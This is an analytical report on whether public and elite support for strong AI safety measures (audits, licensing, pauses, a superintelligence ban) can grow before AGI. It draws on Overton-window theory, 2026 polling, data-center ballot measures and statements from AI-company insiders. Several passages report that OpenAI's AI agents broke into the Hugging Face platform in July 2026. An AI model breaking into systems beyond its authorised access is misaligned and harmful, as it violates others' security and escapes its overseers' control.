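# Can political support for strong AI safety measures grow before AGI arrives, and would the measures work?

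## What the Overton window is and what the question asks

The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without seeming extreme. Joseph Overton, an executive at a free-market think tank in Michigan, devised the idea in the mid-1990s, and people across the political spectrum now use it to explain why some proposals get a hearing and others do not. In AI policy, people mostly use the term when arguing about strong measures, such as mandatory audits of the companies that build the most capable systems, or an international ban on AI far more capable than people. This report asks whether such measures can enter the window and become working rules before companies build AI that matches skilled people at nearly all mental work, and whether they would reduce the danger if they did.

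### Overton's idea

Overton worked at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy. According to the Mackinac Center (2025), he wanted to show potential donors how an organisation that neither fights elections nor votes on bills can still influence policy, so he planned a brochure with a sliding part. *Where the 'Overton Window' Came to Life*, an article from the Center's own news outlet, Michigan Capitol Confidential, describes the sketch he left, a sheet of yellow legal paper numbered 0 to 100 down the side, under a piece of plastic with a slot that shows only 30 to 60. The numbers in the slot are the options a politician would consider. To get a tax rate of 20 percent considered, someone has to slide the plastic until 20 shows.

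The scale on the sheet ran from more government intervention to less. Overton drew it vertically so that nobody would confuse it with the left-right political spectrum, according to his colleague Lehman (2009). After Overton died in 2003, Lehman developed the idea and colleagues named it after Overton.

Russell (2006) set out the reasoning in the Center's first article on the subject for general readers. Politicians want to win the next election, or at least to leave their party strong, and voters punish an officeholder who strays far from their views. So politicians mostly choose among policies that voters already accept, whatever they privately prefer. An advocate whose policy lies outside that range gains little by lobbying them and must first change what people accept. Overton's usual example was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s a politician there could propose small changes to the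 rules on home schooling but could not seriously propose charter schools (publicly funded schools that run independently). As parents heard of such schools elsewhere, the range widened to include them, and new restrictions on home schooling became politically unacceptable.

According to Lehman, social change leads to political change, which then leads to policy change. This order matters a great deal here because social change is usually slow and the question has a deadline, the arrival of AGI. The Center's main example is drunk driving. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after a driver killed her daughter, and the campaign took decades to bring tough penalties to all 50 states.

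The window is often presented with a six-step scale: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular, policy. The scale comes from Joshua Treviño, a conservative writer at a different free-market think tank from Overton's. He published it in 2006 as a rough list of the stages an idea passes through, and offered the window separately as a tool for tracking progress. A post on the left-wing site Daily Kos, whose writer wanted Democrats to learn the method, quotes him at length. Treviño graded Michigan's school policies: home schooling was popular, tuition tax credits were sensible and vouchers were acceptable, even though vouchers had just lost badly in the state. "Acceptable" on this scale therefore means that a politician can propose an idea and survive politically. Treviño added in an email to the post's writer that the method creates political possibilities but does not by itself win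 elections or pass laws.

### Where the idea is weak

Nobody can measure the edges of the window directly. Observers infer them from what people say and what happens to those people afterwards, and in a divided country there may be no single answer. The New Republic argued during the 2016 US presidential campaign that Republican and Democratic voters had separate windows and that no national one remained. The magazine also objected that talk of moving the window credits a few activists with shifts that began among voters. In its view, Donald Trump found a bloc of people who already wanted what he proposed, rather than moving opinion towards his proposals.

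The public and its officials can also have different windows. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Trump and Sanders broke the Overton window* quotes an older Mackinac Center text that defines the range by what politicians "believe they can support and still win re-election". Politicians can be wrong about this. If most voters would accept a strict AI law but legislators think the subject is too strange to take up, the law is outside the window that matters for legislation. Polls would then show public support that no bill reflects, and the easiest remedy would be to inform legislators of that support rather than persuade voters.

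The Mackinac Center's *A Brief Explanation of The Overton Window* says politicians can also move the window by endorsing something outside it, but that this is rare. Lehman likewise says that a few are true leaders, while many others simply face a hard re-election campaign. Neither source counts how often politicians move the window. The Center also has an interest in the claim that they rarely do, because a theory in which ideas from outside government come first supports funding think tanks.

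These weaknesses show up when people apply the idea to AI. Holly Elmore organises PauseAI US, a campaign to halt the development of more powerful AI. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she recalls that when she started, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her a pause was all but impossible and the risk of human extinction too "weird" for a mass movement. About three years later, in mid-2026, she quoted Mitt Romney, a former senator and presidential candidate, calling that risk the country's most urgent priority. She thinks people forget such shifts because they remember themselves as always having been ahead of their time.

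Something has clearly changed. But Romney no longer runs for office, so his words are better evidence of what a respectable person can say than of what an officeholder can say without losing office. Overton's definition is about the second. Elmore is also an advocate choosing her examples, and even she writes that a treaty is a long way off.

### A hard window and a soft one

*Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (Klingborg, Mavor and Stewart, 2026) defines "acceptable" precisely, using a simulation of online discussion. The simulation has 100 agents, simple programs that represent people and post opinions to one another. Each opinion on a topic is a number *a* on a line centred on zero, and the agents face two kinds of limit.

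The hard window has a fixed width *w*. An agent who states an opinion with |*a*| > *w*/2 receives a penalty, much as a platform labels or deletes posts that break its rules. The soft window runs from the lowest to the highest opinion in the agent's memory of recent posts, so its edges are not fixed. An agent who goes past either end receives a separate penalty, like the down-votes a community gives to a comment it finds outlandish.

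Suppose *w* is 3, so the hard window runs from −1.5 to 1.5, and the highest opinion an agent remembers is 1.0. If the agent posts 1.4, it incurs the soft penalty but not the hard one. Another agent who replies to that post remembers 1.4 and can then post opinions up to 1.4 without the soft penalty. But memory holds only the latest 50 posts by others, so the soft penalty eventually applies at 1.4 again unless someone repeats the view.

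Klingborg and his co-authors did not model a legislature, and they present their conclusions about what reduces polarisation as hypotheses for others to test. The distinction is still useful by analogy. Most of what people call the Overton window is soft, because it widens when somebody states a stronger view and bears the consequences, and shrinks again when people stop voicing that view. A president's veto or the two-thirds vote that the US Senate needs to approve a treaty is closer to a hard limit, because it stays in place however far public debate moves.

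### Kingdon's policy window

Political scientists also use the word "window" to mean a short period in which a decision is possible. John Kingdon introduced this "policy window" in a 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda. It is easy to confuse with the Overton window, which is a range of policies. Education Week (2018), for instance, described an Overton window as a fleeting moment in time, which is closer to Kingdon's meaning.

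Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that Kingdon's policy window opens when officials are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal exists, and the people in power have both the motive and the opportunity to adopt it. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention can jump overnight after a dramatic event, but drafting a proposal that experts and officials will tolerate takes far longer, so advocates have to write the solution first and wait for the problem. While they wait, other participants revise the proposal to make it cheaper, more practical and easier to accept, often slimming it down.

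A ban on superintelligence could thus become respectable without a legislature ever having both the time and a reason to vote on it at once. Conversely, a disaster could make legislators desperate to act when the only finished proposal is a mild one. Kingdon's scheme works better as a checklist than as a forecast. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis are sympathetic to it, but in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* they report the common criticism that researchers apply its concepts without defining or measuring them consistently.

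### What the measures are about

The measures concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across nearly all mental work. Definitions differ, so two forecasters whose dates are twenty years apart may be predicting different things. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across nearly all mental work. How quickly it would follow AGI depends in part on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The strongest proposals target loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

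The proposals form a rough ladder from mild to strong.

| Measure | What the rule does | May the company go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers publish safety plans and test results and report serious incidents | Yes |
| Outside audits | Independent examiners get access to models and records and check the developer's claims | Yes, unless the law ties release to the result |
| Emergency stop powers | An official may order a developer to halt training or withdraw a model | Yes, until an order comes |
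| Licensing | Developers need permission before they train or release a model above some threshold | Only with a licence |
| Compute cap or pause | A cap limits the computation that goes into training any one model; a pause halts training or release above some level for a time | Not above the limit |
| International ban | Governments agree that nobody under their authority will build superintelligence, and check on one another | No |

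A cap limits training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Licensing is the biggest step on the ladder of measures, because from there on a company needs permission to proceed. Under the weaker measures, it can go ahead unless somebody objects. The ban has the added difficulty of having to be acceptable in several countries at once, each with its own Overton window.

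The order is only approximate, because it is hard to judge a measure's strength from its name without knowing who may do what, and when. An audit that can block a release is stronger than a licence that an office grants to every applicant, and a stop power that no official dares to use is weaker than either.

### In time, and effective

A measure can lower the risk from AGI only if it takes effect in time and works once in effect. Compulsory audits can fail to meet either condition. Suppose a legislature creates an excellent audit office with the power to block dangerous models, but the office takes three years to hire its examiners and a company builds AGI in the second year, before the audits begin. Now suppose the office opens within six months, but its examiners can inspect a model only after its release and can do no more than write a report. The company would release the same model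 it would have released without the audits.

The chance of success is the chance that a measure takes effect in time, multiplied by the chance that it lowers the risk if it does. If those chances were 50 percent and 40 percent, for example, the chance of success would be 20 percent. A stronger measure may be more likely to lower the risk, but it is usually less likely to take effect in time, because it starts further from what politicians will accept and faces more opponents. A shift in the Overton window is only an early step towards a measure taking effect. After the measure becomes acceptable, somebody still has to pass it, bring it into force and enforce it.

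A policy's political acceptability doesn't show that it will work. The Mackinac Center uses Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as an example of a policy that was once safely inside the window. It became federal law, but virtually no politician would propose it today.

### The period in outline

The company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than the best then available. Governments held their first AI safety summit in England that November, and the European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. California's governor vetoed a safety bill for frontier models in September 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. In mid-2026, by Elmore's account, the White House used export controls to cut off access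 to Claude Fable, a frontier model from the company Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Americans voted in midterm elections on November 3, 2026, but the new Congress does not sit until January 2027, so in early December the old one could still pass laws.

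## How public opinion moves and what polls show

In Overton's theory, politicians choose among the policies that voters already accept. By autumn 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI was developing too fast, and about two-thirds would back a pause when asked in a certain way, but no such policy had become federal law. Part of the reason is that agreement, which is what polls mostly measure, is a poor guide to how much pressure politicians feel.

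### Agreement, salience and cost

Agreement is the share of people who back a policy when asked about it. Salience is how much the issue matters to them and affects their votes, whether or not anyone asks. Willingness to accept downsides is whether they still back the policy if it would, for example, slow economic growth or let another country take the lead.

A policy can have majority support for years and still win no votes for a politician who backs it. Suppose 68 percent of a district's voters favour an AI bill and 25 percent oppose it. If 2 percent of the supporters would switch to a candidate because they back the bill, the candidate gains about 1.4 percent of the district's votes. If 8 percent of the opponents would switch away, perhaps because they work in the industry, the candidate loses 2 percent. The net loss is about 0.6 percent, and spending by the bill's opponents could increase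 it.

After a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, for example, around 90 percent of Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers in polls. The following April, a Senate proposal to extend the checks got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed. A decade later, Congress had still not required them for every sale.

### What people told pollsters in autumn 2026

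In a Politico poll conducted on September 13–15, 2026, more people favoured pausing AI development than continuing it in all six countries surveyed. The polling firm Public First asked respondents whether AI is already good enough and further development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue because more powerful systems would bring significant benefits. Between 45 and 51 percent in each country chose the pause, and between 31 and 40 percent chose to continue. Support for a pause was highest in the United Kingdom and lowest in Germany, according to the Romanian news channel Digi24; the other countries were the United States, Canada, France and Spain. Public First questioned more than 2,000 people in each country, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, according to the Ukrainian outlet Irtafax (2026).

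Respondents to the same poll also rated the risk that AI will destroy humanity. In each country 55 to 65 percent rated it as at least moderate, and on average 12 percent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Few people who really believed that would vote mainly on other issues, so some of these answers probably express unease rather than a forecast.

Later that month the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults. According to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 percent said too slowly. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 76 percent to 54. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A CBS News poll published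 on September 18 had similar results. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people but wanted to slow development rather than stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

The highest figure for a strong measure came from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. The firm asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator sets rules. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68 percent supported the bill, including 63 percent of Republicans, and 25 percent opposed it.

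### How the question changes the answer

Two American polls taken within about a week of each other found different levels of support for a pause, 68 percent in one and at most 51 percent in the other. The difference between their questions probably explains much of the gap. Data for Progress asked people whether they supported a proposal, while Public First asked them to choose between pausing and continuing, and attached a benefit to continuing. Public First's pause option also included the claim that AI is already good enough, which a cautious person could reject.

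A poll's sponsor seems to affect the result less than its format does. In an October 2025 survey analysis, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, put support for an immediate pause until safety is proven at just under two-thirds. The institute has an obvious interest in the answer, but the commercial survey firm Verasight got much the same result that summer from 1,509 adults. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports 67 percent in favour, 16 percent opposed and 17 percent not sure. Verasight's question began "Some experts have proposed a temporary pause" and specified systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". The mention of experts and the promise of an end date both make it easier to say yes. Sponsors mainly influence polls by choosing which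 question to ask and which result to put in the headline.

No pollster randomly assigned respondents to these wordings, so the exact effect of each phrase on support is unknown. The polls suggest that about half of Americans prefer a pause when they hear a case for continuing AI development, and that roughly another sixth will agree to one when they hear no such case.

Poll results on superintelligence itself fall between those figures. In late September the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought people would keep little or no control over it.

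### Whether people would accept a cost

The drawback of AI safety measures that pollsters mention most often is losing ground to other countries. In the Public First poll, 53 percent of respondents in Canada and the United Kingdom would let their country fall behind in AI for the sake of safety, but nearly half of 2024 Trump voters said the United States should not fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in June, 36 percent thought China was already ahead.

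Two Fox News polls show that support shrinks as the commitment becomes more definite. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Preferring a careful approach doesn't commit voters to any particular policy. In May 2026 the pollsters asked whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, and voters split 51 to 49 (Fox News, 2026). Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate and six in ten Republicans did not. An international ban would need that coordination, so it starts with much less support than the headline polls suggest.

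None of these questions mentions a personal sacrifice for the respondent, such as a smaller pension or a delayed medical treatment. They measure what people think their country should risk.

### Change since 2023

Pollsters have to repeat the same question to measure a trend. The best American series comes from Gallup and Bentley University. The figures below, in percent, are from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

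| Answer | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | 40 | 31 | 39 |
| The same, adults aged 18 to 29 | 30 | 36 | 47 |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs within ten years | 75 | 73 | 79 |

The share of adults who think AI does more harm than good fell and then returned to its 2023 level. Only young people have become clearly more hostile to AI. The share of adults who told Pew they feel more concerned than excited about AI changed little, from 52 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in 2025. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete recently rose by seven points in a year, to 27 percent.

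Polls show no clear rise in agreement that AI is moving too fast after the events of summer 2026. In May, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, 71 percent of Americans told YouGov that it was, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in late September was 64 percent. The two pollsters use different samples, so the figures are not evidence of a fall, but they show no surge either. Likewise, support for a pause was practically the same in Verasight's 2025 poll (67 percent) and Data for Progress's 2026 poll (68 percent). Most people who could be persuaded that AI was moving too fast apparently already thought so before the worst incidents. If the incidents changed public opinion, they more likely changed how much people cared than how many agreed.

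### How much AI weighs in people's votes

Gallup measures salience with an open-ended question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone in July 2026, and less than half a percent gave an answer that it files under "advancement of computers/technology". The result was the same in most months from January to July. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that the category reached 1 percent in August and stayed there in September, while 30 percent named the government or poor leadership, 13 percent inflation and 10 percent immigration.

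That measure can miss concern about AI. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may answer "jobs", and someone angry about a data center's effect on electricity prices may answer "the cost of living". Interviews for the September wave also began before the heads of the leading AI companies publicly called for a slower pace. Even so, legislators have little reason to take risks for an issue that one person in a hundred names without prompting.

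In the November exit polls, most voters called AI important when pollsters named it, but they ranked other issues first. NBC's exit poll found that 56 percent of midterm voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Voters could call as many issues major as they liked, and roughly nine in ten said the same of the cost of living and of government corruption (CBS News, 2026). When voters had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. Just before the election, the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

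The 56 percent is still a real change for a subject that few people mentioned in response to Gallup's open question in the spring. Candidates now need a position on AI. But the NBC question combined AI with data centers, so voters worried about extinction and voters worried about noise from a cooling plant would have given the same answer.

### What the data-center votes were about

Data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, were on many local ballots on November 3. Tallies of these measures differ. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) is the most complete and gives results for 41 local measures in ten states, with the votes counted in all of them. Voters favoured new limits in 40. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) also lists 41 measures.

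Other outlets give higher totals, partly because they define a measure differently. Engadget, using the tracking site Data Centers on the Ballot, gives 45, of which five had not yet posted any results. *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*, from the Indiana radio station WOWO, gives 47, with two undecided. In Ohio alone, the tallies range from 18 communities to 21 separate restrictions. Compilers have to decide what counts as one measure, because the city of Wilmington voted on four zoning changes at once, and voters in Piqua banned data centers and recalled three city commissioners on the same day. Ballotpedia covers the whole year, and *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that its list had at least 50 measures by November 4, 46 of them decided in favour of limits. In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* had listed only five.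 In every tally, the industry won only once, in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 percent of voters across the ballot measures rejected data center development, and that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of them.

The data center ballot measures had very little to do with AI safety. The most common rule in the Midwest caps a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, whether the site trains frontier models or stores photographs. Other rules deal with size, farmland, public consultation or the pace of approvals. Ohio voters interviewed for WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) talked about electricity bills, noise, water and secretive officials. Electricity prices had already brought data centers into politics a year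 earlier, when bills were a main theme of elections in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025).

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey that asked 1,000 American adults about having a data center in their community and let them answer in their own words. Sixty-five percent were opposed. Among the reasons, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent the quality of life nearby and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or of the industry, though that was more than mentioned utility costs. One of them wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment".

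Some evidence suggests a closer link. Voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose a local data center, while those who think it will help society are more open to one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Fear of AI could turn people against data centers, a planned data center could turn people against AI, or a general dislike of technology companies could explain both opinions. An exit poll cannot distinguish between these explanations.

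The votes do show people accepting an economic cost, which the national polls hardly test. Voters chose the limits even though the Ohio Chamber of Commerce warned that communities would lose jobs and tax revenue. Its research foundation puts data center investment in the state at $40 billion through 2030. But the voters wanted relief from local nuisances, and a politician can provide that without restricting AI development, by moving the sites or making operators pay for their own power. The White House had already asked operators to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge", according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

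### What changes people's minds

Most people learn about AI policy from others, and on subjects they do not follow closely they tend to adopt the views of leaders they trust. The political scientist John Zaller set out this account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). When leaders of all parties send the same message, attentive citizens of every party move together, but when leaders split, their followers split too, with the most attentive moving furthest apart.

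AI may be starting to become a partisan issue. In the Data for Progress poll, Republicans were nine points less supportive than Democrats. The industry's leaders then called for a slower pace, and Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax. In AP-NORC's poll, taken afterward, the gap was 22 points. The two polls used different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive. Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet, with 23 percent trusting the Democrats more, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither.

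Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, expects personal experience to calm people. He told Politico that its poll fits the usual pattern of a technology panic, and pointed out that in every country except Spain at least a third of respondents had used AI rarely or never. "For now, fear exceeds experience", he said, but he expects experience to catch up. So far, American trends point the other way. The share of Americans who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 70 percent in 2026, while opinion grew more negative. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that use is rising as views worsen. Chilson could still be right in the longer term if the benefits become large enough for people to notice in their own lives.

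Campaigners can also try "deep canvassing", a one-on-one conversation in which the canvasser listens without judging, asks about the voter's experiences and shares a personal story. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested it in Miami and reported in *Science* in 2016 that conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In experiments they published in 2020, mostly about immigration, canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven places. The conversations moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and in the first of these experiments, arguments without the exchange of stories had no effect.

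If opinion follows a bell curve and exactly half the public supports a policy, moving everyone 0.08 standard deviations toward it raises support to about 53 percent. At that rate, raising national support by one point would take conversations with nearly a third of all adults. Ordinary campaigning does worse. In Kalla and Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments, the average effect of campaign contact on how people vote in general elections was zero. AI is a newer subject and opinions on it are less settled, so a conversation might move people further, but the effect might also wear off sooner. Canvassing makes more sense for recruiting committed supporters, or for reaching a few hundred legislators and their staff, than for shifting national opinion.

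Messages about AI risk have some effect in experiments. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in 2025 by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or promoted its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe and did not reduce concern about present harms, which some critics had feared they would. In every condition, people remained much more worried about immediate harms. Campaigners can therefore talk about extinction without necessarily distracting people from other harms. But the experiments measured stated concern soon after reading, so they do not show whether the headlines would change anyone's vote months later.

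### The public as a thermostat

Suppose that campaigners do succeed and a legislature passes a first AI law. Christopher Wlezien's thermostatic model predicts that public demand for regulation will then fall. Wlezien published it in 1995, using American opinion on government spending. A person in a cold room wants more heat, and once the heating comes on wants less of an increase, even though the temperature they would like has not changed. In symbols,

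R = P* − P

where P* is the amount of policy the public ideally wants, P is the amount it has, and R is the answer to the usual poll question, whether the government should do more or less. Wlezien found that after spending on defence rose, support for further increases dropped, and he found a similar pattern for a group of social programmes.

Suppose the strictness of AI rules is scored from 0 to 10, and the public wants 6 but has 1. The demand for more regulation, R, is then 5. A disclosure law that raises the actual level to 3 cuts R to 3, even though the public still wants 6. Campaigners who want to move from disclosure to audits to licensing may therefore find less public support at each step.

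Demand recovers if the ideal rises. If more capable systems or another serious incident push P* from 6 to 8, R returns to 5. This is quite plausible with AI because the danger that people want rules against is growing. The model also predicts that loosening the rules, for example through a federal override of state AI laws, would increase the demand for regulation.

The Public First results are a rough check on Wlezien's model. Support for a pause was lowest in Germany, where the European Union's AI Act applies, and highest in the United Kingdom, which has no comparable law. The difference of about six points is larger than sampling error and in the direction the model predicts, but the two countries differ in too many other ways for this to be much of a test.

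The model also depends on the public noticing what the government has done. Wlezien and Stuart Soroka found the response strongest in the policy areas that matter most to the public. Few people follow AI legislation, so a signing ceremony for voluntary promises could reduce demand more than a binding technical rule that nobody hears about. Local votes may have a similar effect. If a city bans large data centers, many of its voters have got what they wanted and may press Congress less hard, even though AI companies train their models as before.

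## How insiders and campaigners change what can be said

People answer polls in confidence. At work, on television or in Congress, others can react to what they say, so they may say something different. If many people in the AI industry privately want strong measures but keep quiet, public debate could change quickly once a few of them speak. But a few speakers will change little if the others are quiet because they disagree with such measures.

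### Hidden views and thresholds

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating what you want because you expect others to punish you for telling the truth. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that people weigh the satisfaction of being honest against the damage to their reputation, and that the damage shrinks as more people say the same thing. A view that most people hold can therefore stay out of public debate for years while each of them waits for others to voice it.

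In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of how such a wait can end. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Granovetter's example was a riot, but speaking out works the same way. In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 speaks unprompted. The person with threshold 1 sees one speaker and joins, then the person with threshold 2 sees two speakers and joins. The chain continues until all 100 have spoken.

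If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still speak, but everyone else would need to hear at least two people speak first. The other 99 would therefore stay silent.

A survey would find almost the same opinions in both crowds. Granovetter found the same sensitivity with a more realistic spread of thresholds, a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people in 100 act if the standard deviation is 12.2, but nearly everyone does if it is slightly larger.

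This makes sudden shifts very hard to predict. Nobody can see other people's thresholds, and people may not know their own. Kuran applied the idea to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989. He cited a poll taken afterwards in which East Germans were asked whether they had expected such a revolution a year earlier. 5 percent said yes, 18 percent said yes, but not so fast, and 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

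Some campaigners expect something similar with AI. Phil Aroneanu runs Irreplaceable, an American group that wants to halt frontier AI development. He said of politicians who oppose AI rules that "once that position really breaks, I think it's going to break dramatically", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Granovetter's model allows for such a sudden change, but it also allows for a lone speaker whom nobody follows, and it doesn't predict when either would happen. It also assumes that all speakers have equal influence, whereas a Republican senator might follow two Republican colleagues and ignore a thousand engineers.

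### From the pause letter to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter called for a six-month pause and asked governments to impose a moratorium if AI companies refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading company paused, and Musk founded his own AI company that year.

That May, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about his earlier remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal went on to talk about jobs, and so did Altman in his reply. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". In a comment on a post about honesty by the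 campaigners Leahy and Gabe, a reader gives the exchange as an example of an insider holding back.

Two weeks later, Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed it, according to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. The statement named no policy, so the heads of AI companies could sign it and keep building AI, but it made the subject respectable. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it to the European Parliament that September.

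In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a much stronger measure, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Signers ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. *AI Safety Briefing*, an unsigned campaign handout, reports more than 136,000 signers in total. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Eleven months after the statement, Sanders and Casar included the same core demand in their bill.

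In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, 1,224 employees of those companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the number of signatures to the letter's wording. The drafters asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown. They wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "shutdown", and they did not spell out the worst dangers. Employees could therefore sign without taking a view on how likely extinction is. In Granovetter's terms, the drafters lowered the threshold for speaking, and each signer then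 learned how many colleagues were also worried.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at both Anthropic and OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, "but I hear the same people express fear privately". This is preference falsification as Kuran defined it, though one man's account cannot establish how common it is. Coxon called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot that could make companies more willing to slow down. He also thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

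Other researchers had left with similar warnings. Mrinank Sharma wrote that the "world is in peril" when he quit Anthropic in February. But in September, important members of staff who were still at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). One of them, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. He qualified his warning by saying that the risk from present models is low and that his worry is superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement (Financial Express, 2026, *'I resigned from Anthropic'*).

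Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a web page of dated quotations, lists the statements that followed. On September 10 Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down". On September 12 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between governments. Two days later Altman wrote that losing control of the future to AI was one of two ways progress could go very badly.

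In six days, public alarm spread from a researcher who had quit to the heads of two competing companies. This looks like Granovetter's chain, but the speakers may have been reacting to the same events. They all knew about the July break-in, and Hubinger said that recursive self-improvement was arriving faster than Anthropic had expected. Amodei may also have planned his essay before Coxon resigned. ASCII.jp's *「AIが全人類を死なせる可能性」Anthropicの研究者から警告相次ぐ* (2026) reports that some users of the social network X suspected an organised publicity campaign for regulation, but that no independent evidence has confirmed it.

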